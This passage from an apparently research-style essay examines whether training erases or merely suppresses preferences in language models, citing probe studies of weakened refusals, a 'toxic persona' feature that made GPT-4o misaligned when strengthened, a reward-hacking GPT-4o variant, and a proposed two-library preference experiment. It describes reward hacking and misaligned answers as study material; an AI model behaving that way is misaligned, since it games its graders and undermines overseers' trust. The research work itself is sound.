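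The change appeared slightly later, just before the answer began. At that point, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other models. In one model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

This rules out one kind of erasure, in which the model can no longer tell which requests are harmful, but it doesn't show that a preference for refusing them survives. Similarly, a rat that no longer likes almond can presumably still taste it. Cao and colleagues also point out that a probe can detect information in a model's internal activity without showing that the model uses it.

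Wang and colleagues measured something closer to a motive. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found one they called the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though models trained on that mix still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in the version of GPT-4o that had learned to hack rewards.

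Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features of this kind in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Nobody had trained those aligned models to misbehave, so finding such a feature is not evidence that later training has hidden an old preference. Models can acquire these features from villains in their pretraining text. Better evidence of suppression would be a feature that remained more active in a corrected model than in the original, even though both gave the same answers.

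### The missing experiment

None of these studies is a true counterpart of the flavor experiments. A counterpart would pair a neutral feature with reward, end the pairing, make the original reward worthless to one group of models, and then offer the models a choice. The cheese study is the closest, but its researchers taught and rewarded the preference itself, whereas almond had only accompanied sugar. They also never changed what the reward was worth.

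Training can fail to instill a preference in the first place. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a plan to give models a harmless preference for owls, using 50 examples in which the answer to a question about a favorite animal was always "owl". The researchers dropped the plan because the preference did not form reliably.

A workable version might use two invented code libraries that do the same job equally well. The model would choose one for each programming task, and the grader would pass 80% of programs that used the first library and 60% of those that used the second. The prompt would leave the choice open, because if it dictated the library, all answers to it would earn the same average reward and teach the model no preference. Other copies of the model would train with the pass rates swapped, and a control group would train with equal pass rates for both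 libraries.

In the next phase, both libraries would pass equally often, and the researchers would leave out any penalty for moving away from a reference model. Half of the copies would then read documents that convinced them that developers now discard the scores. The researchers would need to check that these copies had stopped valuing the scores, just as experimenters check that a rat now refuses the sugar. Finally, every copy would choose between the libraries on new tasks, with learning switched off.

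If only the copies that read the documents lost the preference, then the preference had depended on the score. If both groups kept it, they might be acting from habit or might value the library for itself. The researchers could then adapt the test suggested for the key-collecting agent by resuming training but making the favored library available only through an unfamiliar extra step that carries a small penalty. A model that kept taking that step would be the best candidate yet for valuing the library for itself.
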